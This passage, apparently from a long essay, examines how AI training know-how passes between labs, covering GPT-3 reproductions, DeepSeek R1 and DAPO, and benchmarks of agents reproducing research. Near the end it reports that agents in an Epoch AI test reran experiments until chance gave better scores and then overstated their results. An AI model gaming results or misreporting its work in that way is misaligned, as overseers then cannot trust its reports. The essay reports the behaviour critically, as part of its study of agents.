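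Meta's own tests were less favorable to OPT. Zhang and colleagues found that, without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. With examples, they describe the two models' averages as about equal in the text of their paper, but describe OPT's as lower in the caption to the relevant chart.

Small differences like these mean little because scores depended heavily on how the testers asked the questions. In one test of common sense, Liang and colleagues had OPT choose the most likely ending to a passage. It scored 79.1% when they presented each ending separately, close to the 79.3% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3. When they listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing. On another test, changing the wording around a question lowered BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%. The original GPT-3 also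 scored 0.376, 0.611 or 0.636 out of 1 on the same reading test, depending on which worked examples it was given first.

Yang also compared OPT and BLOOM with the newer versions of GPT-3 in use by 2023. OpenAI had trained those further to follow instructions, and one of them won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models in tests by Liang and colleagues. Yang argued that OPT and BLOOM remained much worse even after other teams had given them similar training. If so, much of the gap that users noticed came from post-training, which the 2020 paper did not cover. The evidence on pretraining suggests that teams with a good paper, borrowed code and experience with smaller models came close to reproducing GPT-3 but fell short.

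### The cost of rediscovery

A team that has to rediscover what another team knows should need more experiments before its final run. The experiment multiplier, K, is one way to measure this:

K = total compute spent on the project / compute of the final training run

A K of 1 would mean that the team trained the model correctly the first time, with no tests. If a published paper saved the second team many experiments, the second team's K should be clearly lower than the first team's.

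Cost estimates from 2022 seem to show a small fall in K, from about 4.1 for GPT-3 to about 3.5 for OPT. GPT-3's final run cost an estimated $12 million and the whole project $49 million. OPT's final run cost an estimated $1.7 million and the whole project $6 million. The final run had become about seven times cheaper, but mainly because the chips had improved.

The fall in K is too small and too uncertain to support any conclusion about know-how. GPT-3's total could plausibly have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million, and OPT's from $4 million to $10 million. More fundamentally, both totals are estimates made by multiplying the cost of the final run by about three, with a range from two to five, rather than figures from either company's accounts. The difference between 4.1 and 3.5 is probably a side effect of combining wide ranges, and is not evidence of how many experiments either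 team ran.

Figures that come from the teams themselves are more useful.

| Model | What the figure rests on | K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Assumed multiplier | 4.1 |
| OPT-175B | Assumed multiplier | 3.5 |
| OPT-175B | Meta's estimate that the whole project cost about twice the final run | 2 |
| BLOOM | The final run's 37% share of the project's carbon emissions | 2.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | The final run's share of chip time, about two-thirds | 1.5 |

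Carbon emissions measure compute only indirectly, and Meta's figure includes time when the chips were idle. Still, all three teams seem to have used between 0.5 and 2 times as much compute on everything else as on the final run. No comparable figure exists for GPT-3, so we can't say how much compute its paper saved them. One researcher at an industry lab thought a team learning from scratch might use ten times as much compute on experiments as on the final run.

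A low K isn't always a sign of skill, either. EleutherAI's was the lowest, which Biderman attributed partly to how much the team had learned from its smaller models, but also to the team being short of chips and testing less than it should have, and said it "probably got a bit lucky". For two merged labs, K would be more informative if the company measured it for the same team before and after that team received the other lab's methods.

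### Whether compute was the real obstacle

Some people who study how AI models spread think most would-be imitators lacked chips rather than skill. By September 2022 about a dozen teams had built models in GPT-3's class, and none seems to have been a university, a volunteer group or a very small company working alone. Small teams did well when somebody else paid; for example, probably only three of BLOOM's hundreds of contributors ran the engineering and production work. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model, said a high-school student could do it with Megatron-LM and enough money.

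Money and skill can partly replace each other, as a simple formula shows:

Q = B × U / (K × D × P)

At 2022 list prices, GPT-3's calculations would have cost about $0.8 million if the chips had run at full speed. A team with $1 million therefore needed U/(K × D) to be about 0.8, where U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed the team achieved, K is its total spending on computation divided by its spending on the final run, and D is the fraction of the list price it paid. A team could reach 0.8 by using half the chips' speed, spending no more on experiments than on the final run, and paying 30% of the list price because it owned its hardware. Only a top lab was likely to manage all three.

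With $10 million, a much less practised team could succeed even if it used only 30% of the chips' speed, had a K of 5 and paid 63% of the list price. The top lab's advantage over this team is a factor of about 1.7 from running the chips better, 2.5 from needing fewer experiments and 2.1 from cheaper hardware. The first two come from skill, and together they are equivalent to having about four times the budget. The inputs are guesses, but they suggest why a university needed a very skilled team to train a model at GPT-3's scale and a rich company did not.

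This argument is better at explaining who copied GPT-3 than how fast know-how passes between teams. Two merged frontier labs would both have plenty of chips, so a shortage would not slow their learning. Fourfold waste would also be much harder to tolerate on a frontier budget than on a project costing a few million dollars.

Knowledge can also reduce the compute needed to train a model. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A training run takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about a third as many calculations. A model with the same loss may not have all the same abilities, but this threefold reduction, available to anyone who read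 the paper, is nearly as large as the fourfold advantage of an expert team.

### Cheaper copies and shorter lags

GPT-2 has become much cheaper to reproduce after years of this kind of codification. OpenAI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 2019 for about $43,000, according to an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding members. In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced it in 24 hours for $672 on a single eight-chip machine, using llm.c, a compact training program he had written. By early 2026 his free training kit, nanochat, could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests in about three hours for roughly $73.

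The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years. Faster chips account for part of the fall, and better data and training methods for much of the rest. The kit is close to turnkey in Collins's sense, but the $73 covers only the final run, which is the cost of using a skill after an expert has packaged it. It excludes the experiments that Karpathy and other contributors ran to find the settings, as well as Karpathy's own long experience, so it doesn't measure the cost of acquiring the skill.

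Outsiders can't measure the cost of copying a current frontier model in the same way, because its developers publish far less than OpenAI did in 2020. But they can measure how long it takes for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to reach similar scores. For GPT-3 it took about two years. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones.

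The three-month lag doesn't measure how long it takes to learn a rival's methods, because the developers of open models work on the same problems in parallel, hire people from other labs and can study a rival's model as soon as it goes on sale. Closed labs may also hold back finished models for months, which would make the measured lag too short. Even so, such a short lag makes it unlikely that frontier results depend on secrets or skills that capable outsiders would need years to acquire. It doesn't show whether those outsiders are as efficient as the leaders or spend more to reach the same scores.

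## Attempts to reproduce reasoning models

Teams that copied GPT-3 were mostly copying its pretraining. The next major effort to match a rival's model focused on post-training and went much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, matched o1's mathematics scores about four months later and published an outline of its method. Another team followed the outline, and its first results were far worse than DeepSeek's. That team then published every change it had made to catch up, which shows unusually clearly what a published method can leave out.

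### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. To train one, engineers collect questions whose answers software can check, such as competition mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each question, the software marks them, and each update to the model makes the correct answers more likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, which it had published in early 2024, judges each answer against the others in its group:

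advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets 4 right, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. Clipping limits how far any probability can move in one round, because large jumps can ruin the model.

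Small choices probably matter more here than in pretraining, because the model learns from its own answers rather than from a fixed set of text. A slightly wrong setting in reinforcement learning changes those answers, and so what the model learns from in the next round. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DAPO*, the study that caught up with DeepSeek, that minor differences in data or hyperparameters can grow in this way into very different results. The feedback is also much sparser, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score for all of them, while pretraining corrects the model at every token.

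A default setting can make a good method look bad. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly as well when that setting was 1.0.

Researchers had met this problem years before reasoning models existed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that reproducing the best results was "seldom straightforward", partly because results varied by chance. They also found that two programs for the same algorithm could perform drastically differently, according to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that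 most of PPO's gain over a rival algorithm, TRPO, came from details that appeared only in the code or that papers mentioned in passing.

Such details are explicit knowledge only for people who have the code, because the paper omits them. Even those people may not know which of the code's many details matter.

### Four months from o1 to R1

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users but charged them for it. Its reasons for hiding it, which Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, included competitive advantage.

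Rivals therefore had to work out what to reward, whether the model needed human examples of good reasoning, and how capable it had to be before training began. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but the steps were hard to define and judge, and a model used to grade them could be exploited. It also tried tree search, which had worked for Go, but a language model has far too many possible continuations to search. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler approach, using fixed rules to reward a correct final answer in the right format and letting the model find its own way of getting there.

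DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without any worked examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. R1, which went through further stages that made its reasoning easier to read, scored 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for the December version of o1.

The method had failed in DeepSeek's first attempts, which used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. DeepSeek saw gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A team that could afford only small models might well have given up on the method.

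The successful training runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, both on the same 512 chips, so most of the four months must have gone on other things. Guo and colleagues put the cost of both runs, including data preparation, at $294,000 in chip rental. That excludes the base model (the pretrained model on which post-training starts) and the earlier experiments.

The four-month interval is a poor measure of how long DeepSeek took to learn OpenAI's method. DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning for mathematics since before o1, and it may have spent part of the interval waiting for R1's base model, which came out only in December 2024. Other labs also moved quickly. Google and Alibaba had released reasoning models by the end of 2024, although Alibaba's preview model scored only 50% on the AIME. Four months is also close to the three-month average lag that Epoch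 AI later estimated for open-weight models.

### DAPO's climb from 30 points to 50

DeepSeek's January paper described the algorithm, the reward rules and the order of the stages, but left out most of the settings. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried the algorithm on Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning on the same model. The team's first run reached only 30%.

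By 17 March 2025, about eight weeks after R1's release, Yu and colleagues had reached a score of 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They released their code and data and reported the score after each change.

| Change, in the order added | Problem it addressed | AIME score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | Good reasoning counted as wrong if it ran out of space | 36 | 6 |
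| Clip-Higher | Answers became too alike | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | The penalty for length was too abrupt | 41 | 3 |
| Token-level loss | Tokens in long answers counted for too little | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | Many questions had nothing left to teach | 50 | 8 |

Two of the changes concern answers that hit the length limit. By default, the software cut these answers off and penalized them, even if the reasoning had been sound up to that point. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off answers out of the update. Soft overlong punishment adds a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily up to the 20,480-token limit.

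Clip-Higher loosens the usual clip, which lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% of its current value per round. That doesn't limit a token at 90%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unusual choices therefore gain probability slowly while familiar ones come to dominate, until the model writes nearly the same answer every time. The team raised the limit to 28%. A token that grew as fast as the clip allowed would then go from 1% to 50% in about 16 rounds instead of about 22.

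Token-level loss gives every token equal weight. GRPO first averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers and was penalized too little for rambling in bad ones. Switching to token-level loss added only a point, but it made training more stable.

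Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. As the model improved, this happened with more questions, so less of each batch was useful. With dynamic sampling, the team's software discards these questions and draws new ones until the batch is full.

The individual gains are less certain than the total. The team averaged scores over 32 attempts, but the 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one percentage point is less than a third of a question. Each gain also depends on the changes already in place, so adding them in a different order could have given different numbers.

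It is also unclear whether these were the details DeepSeek had left out. According to settings that DeepSeek published later, its run on the same base model allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, so fewer would have been cut off. DeepSeek may therefore have had little need for the two changes for overlong answers, which accounted for 9 of the 20 points. Its run also used code and science questions, not just mathematics.

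The clip setting is the best candidate for something DeepSeek knew but had not explained. In the revised paper, DeepSeek credits one researcher, Zhibin Gou, with a "large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO. The paper gives a clip value of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, compared with the usual 0.2. At 10, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 11% in a single round. The paper doesn't give the value for the run that scored 47%, so outsiders still can't say how much of the gap the clip setting explains. They also can't tell whether DeepSeek withheld the detail in January or didn't think it worth mentioning, the same uncertainty Collins's visiting physicists faced.

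Each of the five changes fits in a few lines of code, and a colleague with access to DeepSeek's software could have compared the two programs on the first day. Without that access, finding the changes took skill. Yu and colleagues monitored answer length, rewards and the variety of the model's choices to see where a run was going wrong. They admit that even changes they had analysed carefully often had results they did not expect.

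### Turning tricks into rules

Seven months after *DAPO*, a much larger study tried to replace this kind of trial and error with forecasts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the field as "more art than science" and spent more than 400,000 chip-hours testing common choices, mainly on mathematics. That is over twice the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together, and on newer chips. They fitted each run to an S-shaped curve:

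R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of test questions the model answers correctly after C chip-hours of training, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the value R would reach with unlimited training. M is the number of chip-hours at which R has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

The curve separates choices that raise the ceiling from choices that only help the model reach it sooner. Larger batches raise the ceiling, but in this case the model took longer to approach it. With 768 answers per batch, the ceiling was 0.61 and the model was halfway to it after about 2,500 chip-hours. With 2,048 answers, the ceiling rose to 0.645, but the model needed about 10,900 chip-hours to get halfway. An engineer who compared the two in a short test would have chosen the smaller batch, despite its lower ceiling.

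Rounding errors also had a large effect. Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to write answers quickly and another to update the model. The two round their numbers slightly differently, so they calculate different probabilities for the same token, and the algorithm uses the ratio of those probabilities in every update. The developer MiniMax had already traced most of the mismatch to the model's final layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, this change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

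The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which contains no new methods. It had a higher ceiling than the recipes of DeepSeek, *DAPO*, MiniMax and the French company Mistral. The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run accurately predicted the second half. The researchers also found that, at the smaller batch size, training usually became unstable once the length limit was cutting off 10% to 15% of answers, a warning sign that anyone can check.

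Some of *DAPO*'s advice was soon outdated. Two newer formulas for updating the model allowed much higher peak performance than *DAPO*'s formula, and *DAPO*'s averaging method mostly affected training speed. Forcing the model to stop thinking and answer worked at least as well as penalizing length. Leaving out questions the model could not learn from still helped.

When the researchers took the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. Even the 32-bit fix made little difference on the main model, though it helped a larger one. Several of the choices seem to protect against the same kinds of instability, so removing any one of them does little harm. When labs merge, a team that borrows a single trick from its new colleagues may therefore see no benefit, because its own recipe already solves the problem another way, and may wrongly conclude that the trick is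 useless. This is another reason to reproduce the other lab's result before changing anything, although each one-at-a-time test in this study took 16,000 chip-hours.

Later work has extended the rules without settling them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the S-curve flattens only at more compute than most teams can afford, and tests a simpler law in which performance rises steadily with each doubling of compute. Both laws fit the observed runs almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow regular patterns as compute grows, but it studies reinforcement learning outside language modelling.

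Reasoning performance still varies substantially among models trained with similar amounts of compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which lists data selection and post-training among the complications. The open rules are strongest for mathematics, where software can check the answer. Guo and colleagues found it hard to build reliable rewards for tasks such as writing, where the model may learn to get high marks without doing the task well. Choosing those rewards probably still takes the most judgement.

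### Why rivals caught up so quickly

Reproductions of reasoning models owe much of their success to good base models. Yu and colleagues could download a model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and needed only to elicit that knowledge. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess as a test case, found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models also suggest that the base model matters. Public base models help explain why so many teams could follow DeepSeek, but they can't explain how DeepSeek matched o1, because it built R1 on its own base model.

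Some people suspect that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that their base model may have learned from these indirectly, but they deny deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in that account, but it also tested its reinforcement learning method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The model reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. This suggests the method can work without any text from o1, but it doesn't show that R1 would have been as good without OpenAI's outputs.

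Teams that came after DeepSeek had far more useful outputs to work from, because R1 showed its reasoning. In a technique called distillation, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% using reinforcement learning alone and 50% in *DAPO*. A team can get most of a rival's performance this way without learning how the rival achieved it.

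Leaks through staff are harder to assess, since nobody would report one in a paper. The *DAPO* team's first score of 30% suggests it had no inside help from DeepSeek, at least at the start. DeepSeek's failed experiments with step-by-step rewards and tree search are weaker evidence that the company had no detailed account of o1. But a leak could have been as small as a remark that neither method was necessary, which might have saved months.

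Knowing that something can be done also helps other teams. OpenAI's announcement showed that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked at scale, which made it easier to justify devoting chips to the idea. Britain's bomb encouraged the French in much the same way. DeepSeek was already working in this direction, so the announcement may have affected how much it invested more than what it tried, but there is no way to test this.

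*DAPO* shows the effect more clearly. The team knew that DeepSeek had scored 47% on the same exam with the same public model. When its own run stopped at 30%, it could tell that something was missing and roughly how much. Without DeepSeek's score, it might reasonably have taken 30% as the limit of the method, much as Western physicists had accepted low readings for sapphire. The team still didn't know what to change, but it had a reason to keep looking.

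Base models and knowledge of what is possible would do less to speed up two merging frontier labs, because both already have them. The labs could still exchange code, settings and the reasons behind them, which *DAPO*'s team had to work out for itself. If they agree on measures of success in advance, as the psychologists did, DeepSeek's 47% is a good pattern to follow, because it came with a named base model and a named test. A team that fell short would then know early that it had missed something, while the people who could explain it were still available.

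## Controlled experiments with AI agents as the learners

The *DAPO* team had to work out for itself how to reach DeepSeek's score, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have got there with more detailed instructions. The same engineers can't repeat the work with better notes, because they already know the answer. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and write code over many steps, make that experiment possible. A researcher can give one fresh copy of an agent only the paper, give another copy the paper and the code, and compare the results. The difference shows how much the code helps that agent.

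Agents are imperfect substitutes for engineers. They have read far more than any person, sometimes including the answer, and they can be careless in ways few engineers would be. They also usually can't phone the authors, which is how Collins's laser builders filled many of the gaps in their knowledge. These experiments therefore show only how much the tested agents can learn from a file without its author's help.

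### Papers with and without their code

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose the result in advance, decided how closely the agents had to match it, and limited chip time.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four agents overall, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. It reproduced 27% of the papers without released weights, for which it had to train the model itself, and 12% of those without released code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced 15% of the papers without code, only one paper more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two agents used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 would probably have done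 better.

The drop from 41% to 12% is unlikely to be due to chance, but missing code may not explain all of it. The two groups contain different papers, and authors who release no code may also write vaguer papers or work on harder problems.

People have done much better without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) this way. The papers he tried were older and he judged success differently, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, his record suggests that a paper often contains enough for a patient expert to reproduce it.

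The agents seem to have lacked patience, among other things. Their failed attempts used only 29% of the available chip time on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. When agents successfully rebuilt a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before spending much chip time on it.

Other failures came from inconsistent files. For seven papers, the released model description or settings file contradicted the paper, so an agent could easily measure the wrong thing. A colleague of the author could resolve such a contradiction with one message.

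### Hints of increasing detail

RECLAIM compares different papers. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the same problems with different amounts of help, which is a cleaner test. They used a public race to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss on eight chips. In about a year, competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. For each of 19 records, the agent started from the previous record's code and tried to match the next record. Its score was the share of the speed-up that it recovered:

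share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new time)

If the record had fallen from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, the agent recovered half of the improvement. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the best of the four models. The ranges cover five ways of organizing the agent's search.

| What o3-mini received besides the old code | Share recovered |
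|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 20% |
| A short summary in the style of a paper | 12–25% |
| A plain description of the change | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

Pseudocode roughly doubled o3-mini's score, while the paper-style summary helped little. If engineers learn as o3-mini does, a lab that hands over its internal papers without the code will pass on much less than it expects. With most search methods, o3-mini did worse with all three hints than with pseudocode alone, probably because it used long instructions poorly.

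Zhao and colleagues also had the agent build each record on its own copy of the previous one instead of on the real code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the real code, it had recovered about 60% of the second. Small faults in a copy evidently made the next step much harder, which is another reason to keep the old training stack in use.

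The models in this test date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that four official records set between late 2025 and early 2026 are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent, although it judges the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". A later post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar race with a small image model, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings but Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas. Agents this capable would need fewer hints than o3-mini did.

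### What a good handover adds

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's work can make the same task easier for the next. They had Claude Opus 5 reproduce experiments from 36 recent papers and produce a package containing repaired code, software setup instructions, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices it had made. New agents then attempted the same experiments, starting from either each paper's original release or the package.

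The package raised the average success rate of four models from 76.4% to 92.6%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained the most, going from 67.6% to 90.8%. Opus 5, which had written the package, went from 89.2% to 94.7%. The package therefore made up for much of the difference in skill between the models. It helped even Opus 5 because a fresh copy of the model had no memory of the earlier work.

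These rates are far above RECLAIM's partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,029 of 1,463 measurements that their human testers could reproduce. The package might help less with the rest.

The recovered details were often small. One paper did not explain how to combine several distances between mathematical expressions. An agent working from the original release added them and reported 60, while an agent with the package averaged them and got the correct 15. In another case, the released code silently gave all 10,000 test images the same label. With the package's script, which sorted the images correctly, the loss fell from 8.9 to 2.3, almost exactly the paper's figure.

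Wang and colleagues also compared the package with the files that Opus 5 left behind when nobody asked it to prepare a handover. This smaller test used only Claude Sonnet 5, on 12 of the papers.

| What Sonnet 5 started from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The authors' release | 73.9% |
| Leftover code, scripts and logs | 81.2% |
| The full package | 93.0% |
| The package without the repaired code | 87.8% |
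| The package without the set-up instructions | 88.5% |
| The package without the guide | 89.2% |
| The package without the launch scripts | 89.9% |

Leftover files gave less than half of the benefit. Most labs already have plenty of such files, so the result supports paying someone to organize them before a transfer. However, it comes from only one round of tests, and no single part of the package was decisive.

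Making the package cost about $140 per paper in model fees, which the savings would repay only after 8 to 13 further reproductions of each paper, depending on the model. For a merged company, the higher success rate would be a better reason to pay than the savings. In the first round, the package turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures. A package can also preserve its maker's mistakes along with the useful details.

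Opus 5 made these packages without contacting the authors, so an outsider could recover everything in them from the paper, the code and some trial runs. Most of it was something an author might not think to mention. The experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that an author has and an outsider could not rediscover.

### Collins's three kinds as steps in a program

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to go further and recover all three of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge with software. They treat reproducing a paper as a list of decisions and sort each decision by the first source that settles it. If the paper settles a decision, that knowledge is explicit. Their system, PaperRepro, has a separate step for each of the three tacit kinds, so they could remove one step and see how much worse the reproductions became.

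| Kind | What settles the decision | Extra error without that step |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The papers it cites, with their code | 11 to 16 points |
| Somatic | Running the new code and watching the result | 39 to 42 points |
| Collective | Code and test runs from many similar papers | 26 to 29 points |

The error is the average difference in performance between the agent's code and the official code. Across ten types of task, mostly recommendation systems, forecasting and network data, PaperRepro's error was 10%, compared with 35% for the best earlier system.

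Somatic knowledge appears to matter most, though the scoring exaggerates its importance. Code that would not run counted as zero performance, or 100% error. An agent that can't run its code can't fix even a trivial crash, so some of those 40 points must reflect ordinary bugs.

Li and colleagues also use "somatic" differently from Collins, who meant skills like a cyclist's balance. Their examples for the "somatic" step include the array dimensions in a program and the settings of a training schedule, either of which an author could have written down in a line. Where the author chose one by habit, Collins's older label of unrecognized knowledge fits better, and some are facts about the software that the reader has yet to discover. Li and colleagues classify knowledge by how the learner finds it, whereas Collins asks why the expert has not passed it on. Their classification is still useful for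 planning a transfer, because it identifies what a team can learn only by running the code.

PaperRepro's collective step is further from Collins's account. PaperRepro practised on 191 papers and wrote down recurring tricks, such as ways to normalize data. These notes also improved the work of other models, which suggests they were about the field rather than one model's habits. But Collins thinks nobody can yet make collective knowledge explicit. A list of common tricks is more like a good textbook than like knowing which papers to take seriously, so it doesn't settle his argument with Taber.

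An agent can also learn to fill gaps without anyone writing down the rules. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, removed figures from published papers and trained a model, Faraday, to recreate them by experiment. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and used the much larger GPT-5.5 to write its code. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. A judge built on GPT-5.5 gave the scores, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work where the judge did.

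Faraday was better at scaling an experiment down so that it still tested what it was meant to test, a skill much like the judgement engineers need for an ablation. The skill is tacit in one sense, because nobody can read it in Faraday's parameters. Yet anyone with the file can copy it perfectly in minutes, which no apprentice could do with a master's skill. Polanyi and Collins had no reason to consider tacit knowledge that is easy to copy.

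### Agents that choose the experiments

Of the kinds of knowledge classified in the first section, the sense of which experiment to run came closest to knowledge that nobody can explain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this sense separately from the ability to write code. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A second agent, the same in every trial, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the first model then decides what to try next. Human experts worked under the same conditions, so neither side gained from being better at programming.

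The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read about the subject before they started. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard, then compared how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

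Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is ahead of the experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This matters for the experiment multiplier, K. A project with a K of 3 uses twice as much compute on experiments as on the final run. If a researcher could get the same results from experiments with 2.3 times less compute, K would fall to about 1.9, or to between 1.5 and 2.7 over the whole interval. Two labs with access to the same model would both benefit, without either having to teach the other its judgement.

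Real projects may gain less, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score. The models have also improved much more slowly on another measure, the quality of their final results regardless of compute, which has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. Their speed at reaching expert-level results is improving much faster than their ability to exceed them.

*rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any lab let agents set research agendas or budgets. The study itself asked agents to read a new paper and propose five cheap follow-up experiments. The agents were weak at judging their own proposals, and a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

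### Rediscovering a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. It judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO or could search the internet.

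Sol's method recovered 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated the results in their reports. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People had to check all of the agents' work. A colleague who behaved like this would soon lose the kind of trust that helped the Glasgow physicists through months of failure.

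This doesn't show that a good human team would have done better. SDPO is one successful idea among the many that researchers tried that year, and nobody gave human experts the same chips and asked them to match it without reading the paper.

Epoch AI's follow-up tests are more relevant to transferring know-how. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seemed to remember the SDPO paper from their training. Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method, but it still fell short of the published score. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but that was not enough either. The paper may have left out something important, or the agents may have been poor at following it. An expert who knew SDPO could have told which by watching one failed run.

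TasteVal and Epoch AI's test came out in the same month, and their results seem to conflict on how good agents are at research. But they tested different models on different tasks. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 had to improve a score on a problem someone else had chosen, while in Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5 had to come up with a new method that worked. Improving a score is more like running another lab's recipe, so TasteVal is probably the better guide to that part of a merger.

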